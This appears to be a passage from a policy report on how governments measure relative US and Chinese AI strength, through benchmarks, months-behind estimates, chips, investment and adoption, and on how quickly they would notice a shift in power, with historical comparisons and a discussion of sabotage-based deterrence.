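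Standing firm can also be expensive, as in Powell's example of a state that could deter its rival indefinitely but only by spending heavily every year. If victory were certain, a war that cost three years' output would pay for itself in fifteen years by ending military spending of 20% of output. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, President Eisenhower feared that the permanent cost of deterring the Soviet Union would "either drive us to war—or into some form of dictatorial government". He also wondered whether the United States had a duty to future generations to start a war at the best moment, but the country never started such a war.

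### How often declining states retreat

In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), Paul MacDonald and Joseph Parent surveyed 18 cases since 1870 in which a great power fell in the GDP ranking of great powers. Between 11 and 15 of these states retrenched, depending on how strictly one counts. This is evidence against the belief that declining powers usually cling to everything they hold or lash out at their rivals. Preventive war may still be an important danger, even if it is not a common response to decline.

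Some of these governments had surely noticed their decline, but retrenchment alone does not show that they had. A government can retrench because it is short of money, without having compared its power with that of other states. Britain's cuts in naval spending in 1904 suited a declining power, but they rested on an overly pessimistic view of its finances, not on an accurate estimate of relative power.

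MacDonald and Parent's choice of cases also limits what their survey can show about perception. A fall in rank comes at the end of a process that may have lasted decades. State B takes about thirty-six years to draw level with State A. If State A retrenched in year thirty-eight, it would appear to have responded promptly, although its ministers might have spent most of that time believing that nothing had changed. The survey is therefore better evidence that governments react after a rival overtakes them than that they anticipate being overtaken.

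### Whether rising power brings fear

The bargaining models assume that a rising state wants peace, because its position will improve if it waits. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, note that the models of Fearon and Powell predict that rising states will not go to war, and cite Germany and Japan in the Second World War as weak but rising states that did go to war. Pomeroy (2025), in *The Damocles Delusion*, offers a psychological reason to doubt the prediction. He argues that feeling powerful makes people rely more on gut feelings, rules of thumb and existing beliefs, which leads them to exaggerate threats.

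He tested the idea in two main experiments. In July 2021, 880 adults in Beijing imagined leading a country whose neighbour would have a nuclear bomb within six months. Everyone read that there was a 10% chance the neighbour would eventually use its weapons against them. Half learned that their country was much more powerful and had a 90% chance of stopping the programme by attacking. The others learned that the two countries were similar in power and an attack had a 10% chance of success. On scales from 0 to 10, those leading the more powerful country rated the threat 0.25 points higher and their support for an attack 0.26 points higher.

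In May 2024 Pomeroy ran a similar experiment with 1,434 adults in the United States and added a group whose country was much weaker than its neighbour, with a 5% chance of success. The powerful group agreed more strongly than the weak group that the neighbour had aggressive intentions, by 0.24 points on a seven-point scale. Its support for an attack was also 1.21 points higher on a ten-point scale. Pomeroy attributes 77% of the difference in support for an attack to intuitive thinking.

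In both experiments, the more powerful country also had a much better chance of a successful strike, so the effects of power and of better odds are hard to separate. Someone who supports an attack with a 90% chance of success and opposes one with a 5% chance may be reasoning carefully. One of the three questions that measured intuition in the American experiment asked whether it would be better to take risky military action now, and a high chance of success is a good reason to say yes. The 77% figure is therefore weak evidence about gut feeling. The higher ratings of the neighbour's hostility are harder to explain this way, but the increase was small.

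Pomeroy also reanalysed interviews that other researchers had conducted with 245 members of the Russian elite in Moscow in 2020. Those who thought that Russia's strength and influence had grown were more likely to see the United States as a threat. A one-unit increase in his measure of perceived Russian power was associated with slightly more than double the odds of seeing the United States this way (a logistic regression coefficient of 0.76). The coefficients for the danger of NATO expansion and for Ukrainian hostility, each on a five-point scale, were both 0.18. These are correlations, and people who accepted the government's account of the world might well have believed both that Russia was strong again and that the West was hostile. Pomeroy controls for ruling-party membership, but many people who accept that account are not members.

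His last source is a collection of American foreign policy documents from 1945 to 1988, with 300 volumes and more than 142 million words. He used a statistical model that places words close together if they appear in similar contexts. Words describing the Soviet Union, China and the Viet Cong as threats were closer to words for American strength than to words for American weakness. The differences were reliably above zero but small, all less than 0.1 on a scale where the closeness of any two words runs from −1 to 1. A memorandum on a military threat will naturally discuss what American forces can do about it, so the pattern could come from the subject of the documents rather than the writers' feelings.

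Earlier experiments had conflicting results. Pomeroy cites one by David Rousseau and Rocio Garcia-Retamero in which people on the stronger side saw less military threat, and another by Dustin Tingley that found mixed effects of rising and declining power. In a further experiment by Pomeroy, Americans who read that their country's power had increased over the past ten years agreed 0.33 points more strongly that it faced many threats than those who read that its power had declined.

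Pomeroy suggests from these results that leaders of rising states may feel more fear than leaders of declining ones. If so, a rising state might refuse concessions that would keep it safe until it grew stronger, as Russia did in July 1914. But Russia's leaders thought their country was still weaker than Germany and Austria-Hungary, so it is not clear that they felt powerful. Participants in Pomeroy's experiments were told how strong their country was, whereas the Tsar's ministers had a weak army and expected a strong one, and their sense of power could have rested on either.

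## Which numbers governments use to compare national AI strength

An AI power shift is a change in relative power between states caused by differences in how they develop or use AI. British ministers in 1903 had only trade returns to judge their economy by, but officials comparing the United States and China in AI can look at test scores, months behind the leader, chips, investment, patents or adoption, and each gives a different picture. *Is America Winning The AI Race?* (Svab, 2026) quotes Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, as saying that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and reports that most of the ten experts The Epoch Times consulted thought this too apocalyptic. Both sides of that argument have to choose a measure before they can say who is winning.

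### Scores of the best models

Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), states that the performance gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed". In March 2026 the best American model led by 2.7% on Arena, a website where people see two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the leading Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464 (Heffernan, *United States vs China*, 2026).

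The percentage means little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. The difference in points is more informative. By the usual formula for such ratings, a 39-point lead means that people prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. In May 2023 the American lead was more than 300 points, according to figures in Fortune (2026), which implies at least 85%. So the gap on Arena has narrowed a great deal. But Arena records which answer people prefer, and on an easy question they may like the answers of two models of very different ability equally well.

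The US government tests models itself at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, which belongs to the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it called the most capable Chinese model it had tested so far. It treated models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumed that

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty)).

CAISI then estimated the models' capabilities and the tasks' difficulty by fitting the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, or standard tests. On its scale, a 200-point increase roughly triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Claude Opus 4.6, the American model that barely led on Arena in March, therefore had about three times DeepSeek's odds of solving a CAISI task.

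The measured gap between American and Chinese models depends heavily on who picks the tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within six percentage points of GPT-5.5 on well-known public tests of mathematics and science. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and keeps private, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. On a set of hacking puzzles, the scores were 32% and 71%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, which protects it from the charge of picking tests that favour American models. It also gave cyber, software, science, reasoning and mathematics equal weight, which is a judgement call, like the equal weights in CINC. A government that cared mainly about hacking would see a wider gap.

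### Months behind the leader

Politicians usually express the gap between American and Chinese AI as a length of time. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). A CNAS report, published in Chinese in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), puts it at three to twelve months. Analysts calculate such a figure by finding when the best American model first reached a Chinese model's score.

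Estimates vary even for a single model. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about level with an American model eight months older, while the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish implied a gap of two months. DeepSeek acknowledged in its technical paper that the model trails the frontier by three to six months, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, with a December 2025 model overall and a February 2026 model on cyber tasks. CAISI's parent agency put the next version, GLM-5.3, around four months behind on cyber, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry used different tests and estimated a longer lag for the same model in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on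 cyber*, a data note from the research institute Epoch AI.

| Model | Source of the estimate | What it covers | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's published benchmarks, as read by CAISI | Overall | about 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own statement, in CFR | Overall | 3–6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Cyber | about 4 |
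| GLM-5.3 | CAISI's parent agency, in The Straits Times | Cyber | about 4 |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Cyber | 6–7 |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in July 2026 that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, and warned against generalising from these tasks to others. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that open models were four months behind closed ones, but this compares models by how they are released, not by country. A model is open, or open-weight, if its developer publishes the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it. Most leading Chinese models are open and most leading American ones are closed, but OpenAI has released open models and Alibaba keeps its newest one closed.

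Months are also an unreliable unit for measuring a lag, because models improve faster in some months than in others. Suppose American models gain 10 points a year on some index and Chinese models are 5 points behind, a lag of six months. If both countries then double their pace, a 5-point gap becomes a three-month lag, and a six-month lag means a 10-point gap. An official who hears "still six months" will not notice that the gap has doubled. *On Kimi K3*, by the blogger thezvi, makes this point about the model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It puts the model about six months behind, fewer than before, and adds that "the months are denser now".

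Tests of hacking ability show how much AI models can improve in a few months. In a joint report to Congress, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. Part of their evidence is Anthropic's comparison of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with its own Claude Mythos Preview, announced about five months earlier. GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. But GLM-5.3 completed only three of thirteen multi-stage attacks set by the security firm Irregular, while OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The two sets of attacks were not identical, so the comparison is loose, but a model that matches the best one from last spring may still be far behind the best one available this autumn.

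### How a benchmark expires

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI introduced in July 2025. The best model at the time solved about 5% of them. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Epoch had by then corrected the set and reduced it to 43 problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. Even so, the test could hardly distinguish between the leading models any more.

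Under CAISI's formula, the gap between two models' test scores can shrink even when their relative ability stays the same. Suppose an American model always has three times a Chinese model's odds of solving a problem. On a moderately difficult test, they might score 63% and 37%. If both improve until their odds are fifty times better, they score 99% and 97%. The gap is now about two points, which is less than one problem on a 43-problem test, although the American model still has three times the Chinese model's odds. An official tracking scores on old tests would therefore see China catch up on every one.

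Something similar is visible in CAISI's own results for DeepSeek V4 Pro. On one mathematics competition it trailed GPT-5.5 by only three points, 96% to 99%, and on the hacking puzzles by 39. In terms of odds, GPT-5.5 was about four times better on the first and five times better on the second. (Near 100%, a single answer can change such a ratio a good deal.)

Replacing an expired test makes the gap between models visible again, but the new scores can't be compared directly with the old ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, changed its method in the autumn of 2026. By late November the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese models did worse on some of the added tests, and American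 companies had also released better models, so no one can tell from the two scores how much of the gap is new.

Rankings go out of date even faster. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the same index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Its rank fell even though the model had not become any worse. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the day after Kimi K3's release. A week later, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint test in which the model reached, on average, step 17 of a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models. But the institutes could run only a few tests, and their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

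### Chips, money and patents

The Stanford index finds no clear American lead in model performance, but a very large lead in the resources used to build models. MeriTalk reports that the United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. But a count of buildings gives a small server hall the same weight as a site that draws as much power as a city.

Chips can be compared more precisely. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, and Nvidia's Rubin R200 can perform 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. China could partly make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Chinese companies also use American chips, which are not included in counts of China's own production. Axios reports that they have smuggled some in, and they rent others in foreign data centres. The Commerce Department tightened its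 rules on these rentals in late 2026, and Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese models may now fall as much as nine months behind.

Computing power is better evidence of a country's future AI strength than of how good its models are now, much as German officers could learn more from Russia's railway building about its strength in 1917 than in 1914. Forecasts based on computing power can still be wrong. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* recalls that the research firm SemiAnalysis had called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later the Chinese company Moonshot, with roughly 300 employees, released Kimi K3.

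Developers who are short of chips can use distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Heffernan reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the United States has about sixteen times as much training compute as China. That alone would imply an American lead of about 13 months, but distillation closes roughly half of the gap. If the estimate is right, China's position depends partly on access to American models, and it would be a mistake to assume that Chinese companies could keep the lag to six months without them. How much these companies distil is disputed, and several deny relying on it.

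Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S. on investment* warns that Chinese state investment funds complicate the comparison. Goldman Sachs, cited by Heffernan, projects that in 2026 the largest American technology companies will spend about $764 billion on infrastructure and related investment and the largest Chinese ones about $102 billion, a smaller ratio of 7.5 to 1. A dollar also buys more research in China, where salaries are roughly an eighth of those in American laboratories, according to Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

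China holds 74.2% of the world's AI patents, although American patents attract more than half of the later citations, according to CIW. Patent counts were a better indicator in 1913, when British and German inventors applied to the same American office and faced the same examiners. China also leads in publications, but neither total includes discoveries that companies keep secret. The United States leads in notable models, by 50 to 30, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

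Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that Americans who fear China's progress often mistake resources such as electricity and researchers for capabilities. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot make up for a shortage of chips. Prominent researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian also points out that evaluations have consistently placed Chinese models behind American ones, while commentators have consistently described China as catching up. If she is right, many Americans perceive a relative decline that isn't happening, as they did with Japan in the 1980s, whereas British ministers failed to notice their country's actual decline.

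### Adoption

Adoption, meaning how widely people and firms use AI, is the hardest of these to measure. Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, a Russian summary of a Foreign Policy article, contends that Washington tracks the quality of models while Beijing tracks how widely they are used. It likens the American approach to the missile gap, when the US Air Force forecast 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles by 1960. China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but the denominator is unclear, so a local official could meet the target by counting phones.

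Industrial robots are easier to count, and China accounted for 54% of those installed worldwide in 2024. But robot counts measure factory automation, and many robots do not use the kind of AI that the benchmarks test.

Analysts often use downloads to measure an open model's adoption. CAISI judged that Moonshot's earlier model Kimi K2 Thinking had not spread widely, because in its first month users downloaded it from the Hugging Face website only a tenth as often as DeepSeek R1. But download counts can differ greatly from actual use, because a hobbyist may download a model and never run it, while a company may download it once and use it to serve millions of customers. The House committees, which obtained documents from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely and that much of this use is hard to track.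 A firm can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing where it came from.

American companies' use of free Chinese models could count towards either country's strength. The committees treat it as growing dependence on China, and compare the models to the Huawei equipment that Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to remove. An economist might reply that companies that cut their costs with these models make the American economy more productive.

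### What governments cannot see

All the lags in months compare released models. If American companies test a new model privately for five months before release and Chinese companies for one, a six-month gap between released models means a ten-month gap between the laboratories. The gap between released models can also overstate the real one, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is too small or too large, because only the companies know what they have finished. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. A foreign government that wanted to know what the model could do had to rely largely on Anthropic's description.

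American officials can examine Chinese models more easily than Chinese officials can examine American ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips and needed only the published weights from DeepSeek. For the joint cyber tests, the British and American institutes used closed American models with the safeguards switched off, which ordinary customers cannot do. This advantage may not last, since Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Even cooperation on safety can look like espionage, and insiders told The Epoch Times that Beijing suspects American security initiatives are designed to assess Chinese capabilities and weaknesses.

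Governments have even less information about how much laboratories use AI to build better AI. CFR suggests that the American lead may be widening for this reason, but the evidence comes mainly from the companies. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, compared with under 1% in February. Anthropic decided what counted as leading and used its own models to make the ratings. A high figure might impress investors or alarm regulators, so the company has reasons to want it higher and reasons to want it lower. Soviet planners, who could at least send inspectors, faced a similar problem when they compiled growth statistics from factory managers' reports.

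Outside comparisons can be self-interested too. Anthropic warned that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 comes from a competitor that gives its product away. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, cited Kimi K3 as a reason not to slow American companies with regulation. DeepSeek's admission that it was three to six months behind deserves more trust than its choice of benchmarks because, like Soviet admissions of weakness, it went against its maker's interest.

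### Invention or diffusion

Which of these indicators matters most depends on how technology makes a state powerful. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the spread of a general-purpose technology matters more than its invention. Steam power, electricity and computers are general-purpose technologies, because they can improve almost every industry. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

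1. Such a technology raises productivity only after firms have rebuilt their methods around it, which has usually taken decades.
2. By then other countries know how it works, so the inventor's head start is worth little.
3. The countries that gain most are those that adopt it across the whole economy.
4. They can do this if they have many ordinary engineers, and close links between universities and industry, rather than a few brilliant laboratories.

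One of Ding's main historical cases is the period before 1914, when the United States overtook Britain as the leading economic power. Ding attributes this to the wide use of machine tools and interchangeable parts in American factories. Germany led in chemistry, and anyone who counted patents and science students would have picked it as Britain's successor. Similarly, Japan led in consumer electronics and memory chips in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States. Ding has also argued that China is much better at producing new technology than at spreading it, so patents and papers exaggerate its strength.

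Three cases are a small sample, and the countries differed in other ways too. The United States in 1900 had a huge domestic market and abundant resources, which would have helped its factories with or without good engineers. Ding's argument is also about long-run economic strength, so it does not rule out a state winning a decisive military advantage from an invention long before the rest of the economy adopts it.

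Those who think a lead in frontier models could itself be decisive usually rely on two claims. The first is that AI can speed up AI research. If models, unlike steam engines, can help design their successors, a laboratory's six-month lead may grow instead of shrinking, which would contradict the second step of Ding's argument. The second claim is that some uses need hardly any diffusion. One agency with one very capable model could search an enemy's networks for weaknesses without any change in either country's factories. McDaniel Wicker, a former Air Force intelligence officer whom Svab interviewed, compares the present to having the atomic bomb just after the Second World War.

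That comparison also suggests the limits of such a lead. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, during which the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. Mythos Preview is a smaller, more recent example of a short lead that brought a real advantage. Before rivals had anything similar, trusted defenders used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Five months later, anyone could download an open Chinese model that could do comparable work. A lead at the frontier is decisive only if its owner can turn it into something lasting before it ends, such as repaired software, a disabled rival or a still larger lead.

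The evidence so far supports Ding more on how fast models spread than on how slowly economies change. Chinese developers have repeatedly come within months of American models, so invention alone has not given the United States a long monopoly. But the decades of delay he describes come from technologies that firms had to install machine by machine, while software can reach millions of users in a week. Automated research could overturn his argument, and governments would need figures that only AI companies can provide to detect it early.

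## How quickly governments would notice an AI power shift

Governments that depend on AI companies for figures also need to know how long those figures stay accurate. British trade returns were still a fair guide to British trade a year later, but a description of the best AI model can be badly out of date within six months. The calculations and historical comparisons in this section are this report's own, and the other arguments come from the authors cited.

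### How fast an estimate goes out of date

METR, an American research organisation, measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need. Several estimates from 2026 have this length doubling about every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.2 months, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives roughly four. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives about three months for progress since 2024, compared with about seven for 2019 to 2025.

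If the length doubles every *D* months, an estimate that is *t* months old is too low by a factor of 2^(*t*/*D*).

| Age of the estimate | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 15 months | 4.4 | 13 | 32 |

If the length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold between one annual assessment and the next. Writing the assessment adds to the delay. If the data are three months old on publication, they are fifteen months old when the next edition replaces them. State A's ministers, using three-year-old statistics, overestimated their country's share by 1.3 percentage points. At a four-month doubling time, three-year-old figures on AI would be too low by a factor of 512.

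How often officials make assessments matters as much as how far they trust new figures. An official who moves his estimate a tenth of the way towards each new figure ends up nine assessments behind a steady trend. If he measures growth in doublings, he will be nine years behind with yearly assessments but only nine months behind with monthly ones, which makes his estimate too low by a factor of about 4.8.

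An official who knows the trend can correct for most of this by projecting the old figure forward. His remaining error comes from the rate he assumes. If he assumes that the figure doubles every four months when it actually doubles every three, his estimate will be too low by a factor of 1.4 after six months and by a factor of 2 after a year. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure systems that handle more than sixteen hours of work, and the best models had reached that length by the spring of 2026. The rate may therefore become uncertain when officials depend on it most.

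### Why AI capability is not national power

An eightfold increase in the length of tasks an AI model can complete does not make an army eight times as strong. RAND (2026) describes competition over AI as five races, including one to develop the most advanced technology, one to turn AI into military power and one to adopt it across the economy. RAND also argues that AI's value to a country depends on its benefits minus the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country could lead in developing the technology and still lose much of its gain to those harms.

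Rapid growth in capability also does not necessarily change the balance between two countries' models. Suppose the leader's best model can complete a 16-hour task and its rival's is six months behind, at 5.7 hours. If both double every four months, a year later they will be at 128 hours and about 45. The lag is still six months and the leader still has 74% of the two models' combined total, but the difference has grown from about 10 hours to 83. In the two-state example, by contrast, State A's share fell while its lead in units hardly moved. The rival still acquires every ability six months after the leader, but more new abilities now appear in each six-month period.

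Economic power would shift far more slowly. If AI raised one country's growth by one percentage point a year above its rival's, its share of their combined output would rise by at most a quarter of a percentage point a year. Soviet leaders faced a growth gap of about that size and took roughly five years to voice their worry. One case cannot establish how long other governments would take, but it suggests that officials could follow AI models month by month and still notice the models' effect on national power years late.

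### DeepSeek R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, and President Trump called the model a "wake-up call" for American industry. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes the release as a "forcing event" that revealed a much narrower gap than many had expected but did not change the competition itself.

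Officials' public estimates did change. In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference that the United States led in AI and chip design and was a couple of years ahead of China. In June 2025 David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, put China perhaps three to six months behind. If both were right about models, Chinese developers had covered just over three years of American progress in eighteen months. More likely, Raimondo's figure was too high or she was thinking largely of chips. The White House soon explained that Sacks had meant models, and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind. So the official view of Chinese models had changed a great deal, but the view of Chinese chips may hardly have changed.

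The comparison is also weak because R1 appeared on the day Trump took office, so the two estimates come from different governments with different policies to defend. Raimondo was arguing for export controls that would preserve an American lead. Sacks was arguing against rules that he thought would slow American companies, and a close race helped his case. As with Lloyd George and Austen Chamberlain, the estimate may have changed because new officials took office.

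*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) quotes a report in The Cipher Brief that senior officials of both administrations said they were surprised by DeepSeek's R1. The report took this as a sign that the intelligence agencies had not warned of what DeepSeek had achieved. But officials who had ignored a warning would also have said they were surprised.

Much of the evidence was already public. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November 2024, and in December it had published a paper on the underlying model, V3, which included the low cost of the final training run that later alarmed investors. The information therefore took about a month to have its full effect, which is a very short perception lag by historical standards. At a doubling time of four months, the best models would have advanced by only about a fifth in that month.

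R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, which had been released in preview four months earlier, so it was good evidence of how well a Chinese company could build models. But it was poor evidence of China's resources for building them. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the United States had about 75% of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15%. Someone who concluded from R1 that the two countries were nearly equal in AI would have overestimated China, the opposite of the mistake made by Germans after 1905, who underestimated Russia because of one defeat.

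### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software. JPMorganChase reports that some people in China call it a "reverse DeepSeek", presumably because it suggested that the United States was further ahead than Chinese observers had thought. The bank does not name these people, and their remark does not show that China's leaders changed their estimate of the American lead.

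Western official figures show no sudden widening of the gap between American and Chinese models. In July 2026, three months after Mythos, Britain's AI Security Institute estimated that the best Chinese models were closer to the frontier on cyber tasks than leading open models had been for most of 2025. Two committees of Congress later cited Mythos to show how quickly a Chinese competitor had approached it. Mythos seems to have changed officials' views of what AI could do to computer networks more than their views of which country was ahead.

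Mythos was a worse measure of the balance of AI power than R1, because any government could run R1 but most had only Anthropic's account of Mythos. Mythos was also evidence of only one skill at one company.

### What the public believes

More Americans think China leads in AI than think the United States does. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a survey of 3,488 American adults conducted on 22–28 June 2026. In it, 36% said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% said the United States was, 18% thought the two were about equal, and 33% were not sure. Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to name China, at 36% each.

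A poll by the London consultancy Public First, published the same month, found something very different. Futurism reports that 51% of Americans thought their own country was leading, 24% thought China was, and 25% did not know. These answers leave no room for the view that the countries are equal, but that does not fully explain the difference. Even if everyone who told Pew that the countries were level had chosen the United States, along with the extra 8% who were unsure, the American figure would have reached only 38%, so the wording or the sample must also have mattered. A historian with only one of these polls would have been confident about American opinion but might have misjudged it.

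The Public First poll covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and respondents in 11 of them put China ahead. The exceptions were the United States, Japan, India and Vietnam. The list of countries in GZERO Media (2026) implies that the eleven include Britain, Canada, France and Germany. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* calls the result a clear majority in each of the eleven, but China could have come first with much less than half of the answers if many people were undecided.

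This public view conflicts with CAISI's tests, which put Chinese models behind the best American ones. People may have been thinking of robots, factories or the number of engineers, where China does lead. Or they may have been expressing how they felt about their country in general, since Republicans, whose party held the presidency, were almost twice as likely as Democrats to tell Pew Research Center that America was ahead. Voters who think their country is losing may still support spending or restrictions that the government's own tests do not justify, and a government that finds its country really is falling behind will have less trouble convincing them of it.

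### Why notice might be quick or slow

AI progress is in several ways easier to track than the indicators of 1903. Researchers publish test results within days of a model's release, and developers explain many of their methods in papers. When companies release a model's weights, foreign governments can examine the model. Leaders are also already watching AI, whereas no British department had comparable orders to watch German chemistry. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that intelligence services need little excuse to spy on a rival's AI projects, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones.

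Markets react faster than any government office, but share prices reflect companies' expected profits, not national power. Investors who sold Nvidia in January 2025 feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for its chips. By the summer its shares had more than recovered. An official who had taken the fall as a loss of American power would have had to reverse that estimate within six months.

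Governments may be slow to notice an AI power shift because much AI progress is secret. In the essay collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps writes that AI has no visible indicators like missile counts, because progress lies in data, private code and computing clusters. Satellites ended the missile gap of 1960 by photographing launchers. They can also photograph data centres, but the photographs don't show which model is running inside or how good it is.

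Kreps considers the long, uncertain period before very advanced AI more dangerous than its arrival, and compares that period to the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. She concludes that faster development could be safer if rivals can track it. But she assumes moderate openness, including published tests and some disclosure about computing power. If companies become more secretive as their models improve, as Anthropic did with Mythos, faster development would leave rivals with less time and less information, so by her reasoning slower development could be safer.

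Even with complete access to the models, governments would still have to estimate a lot. Segal warns that the leading laboratories understand the technology better than regulators do, so governments may be unprepared for breakthroughs. Karl Mueller, another contributor to Kreps and colleagues, expects major economies and armed forces to need more than a few years to absorb AI that matches people at a broad range of tasks. The change would show up in productivity statistics even later. Officials who disagree about whether models, chips or adoption matter most can each find a data series that supports their existing opinion.

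A great-power war would test the military value of AI, as Manchuria tested the Russian army, but nuclear weapons make one unlikely. In the same collection, James Fearon doubts that AI would enable a state to destroy a rival's nuclear forces reliably, partly because the state could never rehearse the attack under real conditions. Smaller wars offer some evidence. Segal reports that the American armed forces used Claude during operations against Iran. A campaign against a much weaker state can show that AI is useful, but it provides little evidence of how American and Chinese forces would compare. Governments could therefore overestimate or underestimate AI's military value for a long time.

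Governments will probably notice a new model within weeks and a lasting change in model quality within months. They could take years to notice a shift in economic or military power, because statistics are slow and no war has tested the military balance. These estimates are inferences from the available indicators, and automated AI research could shorten the delay in noticing economic or military shifts or make it more damaging.

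### Whether a rival would see the moment to act

The sharpest debate about timing concerns sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole dominance through AI. The threat works only if rivals recognise such a bid before it succeeds.

Critics doubt that continuous progress would give a rival state a recognisable moment to attack. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, ask where China would draw the line if the United States moved gradually towards superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost everything. Each step would look too small to justify an attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that AI's help to AI researchers will grow smoothly. Even developers cannot predict how good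 their next model will be at finding software weaknesses, and they can improve a model considerably after training it. A foreign government would face these difficulties while observing from outside.

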